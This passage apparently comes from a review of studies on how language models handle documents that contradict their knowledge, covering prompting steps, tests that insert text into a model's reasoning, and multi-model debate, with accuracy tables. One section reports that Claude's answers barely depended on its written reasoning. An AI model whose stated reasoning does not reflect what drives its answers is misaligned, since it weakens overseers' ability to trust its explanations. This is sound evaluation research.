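| Ordinary prompt | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Prompt that warns of conflicts | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Five steps | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

The warning alone produced about two thirds of the gain. The five steps increased the gain further where a single claim was false, but made no clear difference for dates and distractors. Many altered contexts must have kept useful evidence, because the model did better with them than with no context.

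With the original contexts, the five steps lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.2%, so they would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of contexts were altered. Using them only where needed would avoid much of this loss, but the researchers' conflict detector was little better than random selection. When it sent 30% of the altered cases through the five steps, accuracy was 68.5%, compared with an expected 67.5% if the cases were chosen at random.

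The steps also raised accuracy on altered contexts in three Claude models, from 79.0% to 81.2% in Haiku 4.5, from 76.0% to 80.6% in Sonnet 4.6 and from 79.4% to 82.0% in Opus 4.6. To test whether the written reasoning caused these gains, Chen and colleagues inserted the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into that reasoning before the model answered. Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%. In the Claude models, the change ranged from a slight gain to a relative loss of about 7%.

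Claude's answers thus improved even though they hardly depended on what it wrote about the conflict in its reasoning. The researchers suggest that longer output or Claude's training on multi-step prompts may explain the gains. Claude may also have recognised the inserted sentence as wrong and repeated the comparison, in which case the reasoning could still have affected its answers. Gemini's large drop is ambiguous too, because the inserted sentence both makes a false statement and instructs the model to trust the context.

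### Letting copies of a model debate

In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) first moved the years in ClashEval documents by 20 to 200 years. A model that reliably recalled the fact soon stopped following the document as the error grew. If it rarely or never recalled the fact, it followed the document more than 70% of the time, even with the largest errors.

One remedy, self-reflective debate, uses three copies of a model. A defender reads the document and argues for its answer, a critic argues from memory without seeing the document, and a judge decides whether the document is reasonable. If it is, the system gives the answer based on the document. If not, the system gives the answer from memory when the model's confidence in it is at least 0.90, and otherwise declines to answer.

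The researchers used 300 questions with correct documents and 300 with documents in which years had been altered. Each cell below gives accuracy with correct documents, then with altered ones. In the open debate, three copies of the model read the document, see each other's answers and revise their own.

| Model | Prompt with examples | Open debate | Self-reflective debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3% / 9.0% | 98.3% / 20.3% | 95.7% / 29.7% |
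| GPT-4o | 99.3% / 42.3% | 97.3% / 44.3% | 94.7% / 54.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7% / 16.3% | 98.7% / 29.7% | 95.3% / 49.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7% / 43.0% | 98.0% / 47.3% | 91.0% / 47.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.7% / 9.7% | 98.7% / 22.3% | 95.0% / 28.4% |

Self-reflective debate had the best overall accuracy for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which did better with open debate. But half the documents were wrong, and for GPT-4o, self-reflective debate beats open debate only if more than about a fifth are wrong. The scores for self-reflective debate may also be slightly too high. There were 60 questions at each size of error, but many of the scores are only possible with a smaller total, which suggests that the scoring left out questions the system declined to answer. Counting those as errors would lower Haiku's score from 49.9% to about 47%.

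More rounds of debate don't always improve accuracy. In another version, where one side defended the document's answer and the other the remembered one, judges increasingly sided with the document. Between the first round and the fifth, Claude Sonnet 3.7's accuracy rose from 61.7% to 99.3% with correct documents but fell from 50.3% to 24.7% with altered ones. When the altered date was off by only 20 years, accuracy fell from 46.7% to 3.3%. Debates are also slow. Five rounds on all 600 questions took Llama models about seven hours on three high-end graphics processors, or about 42 seconds per question.
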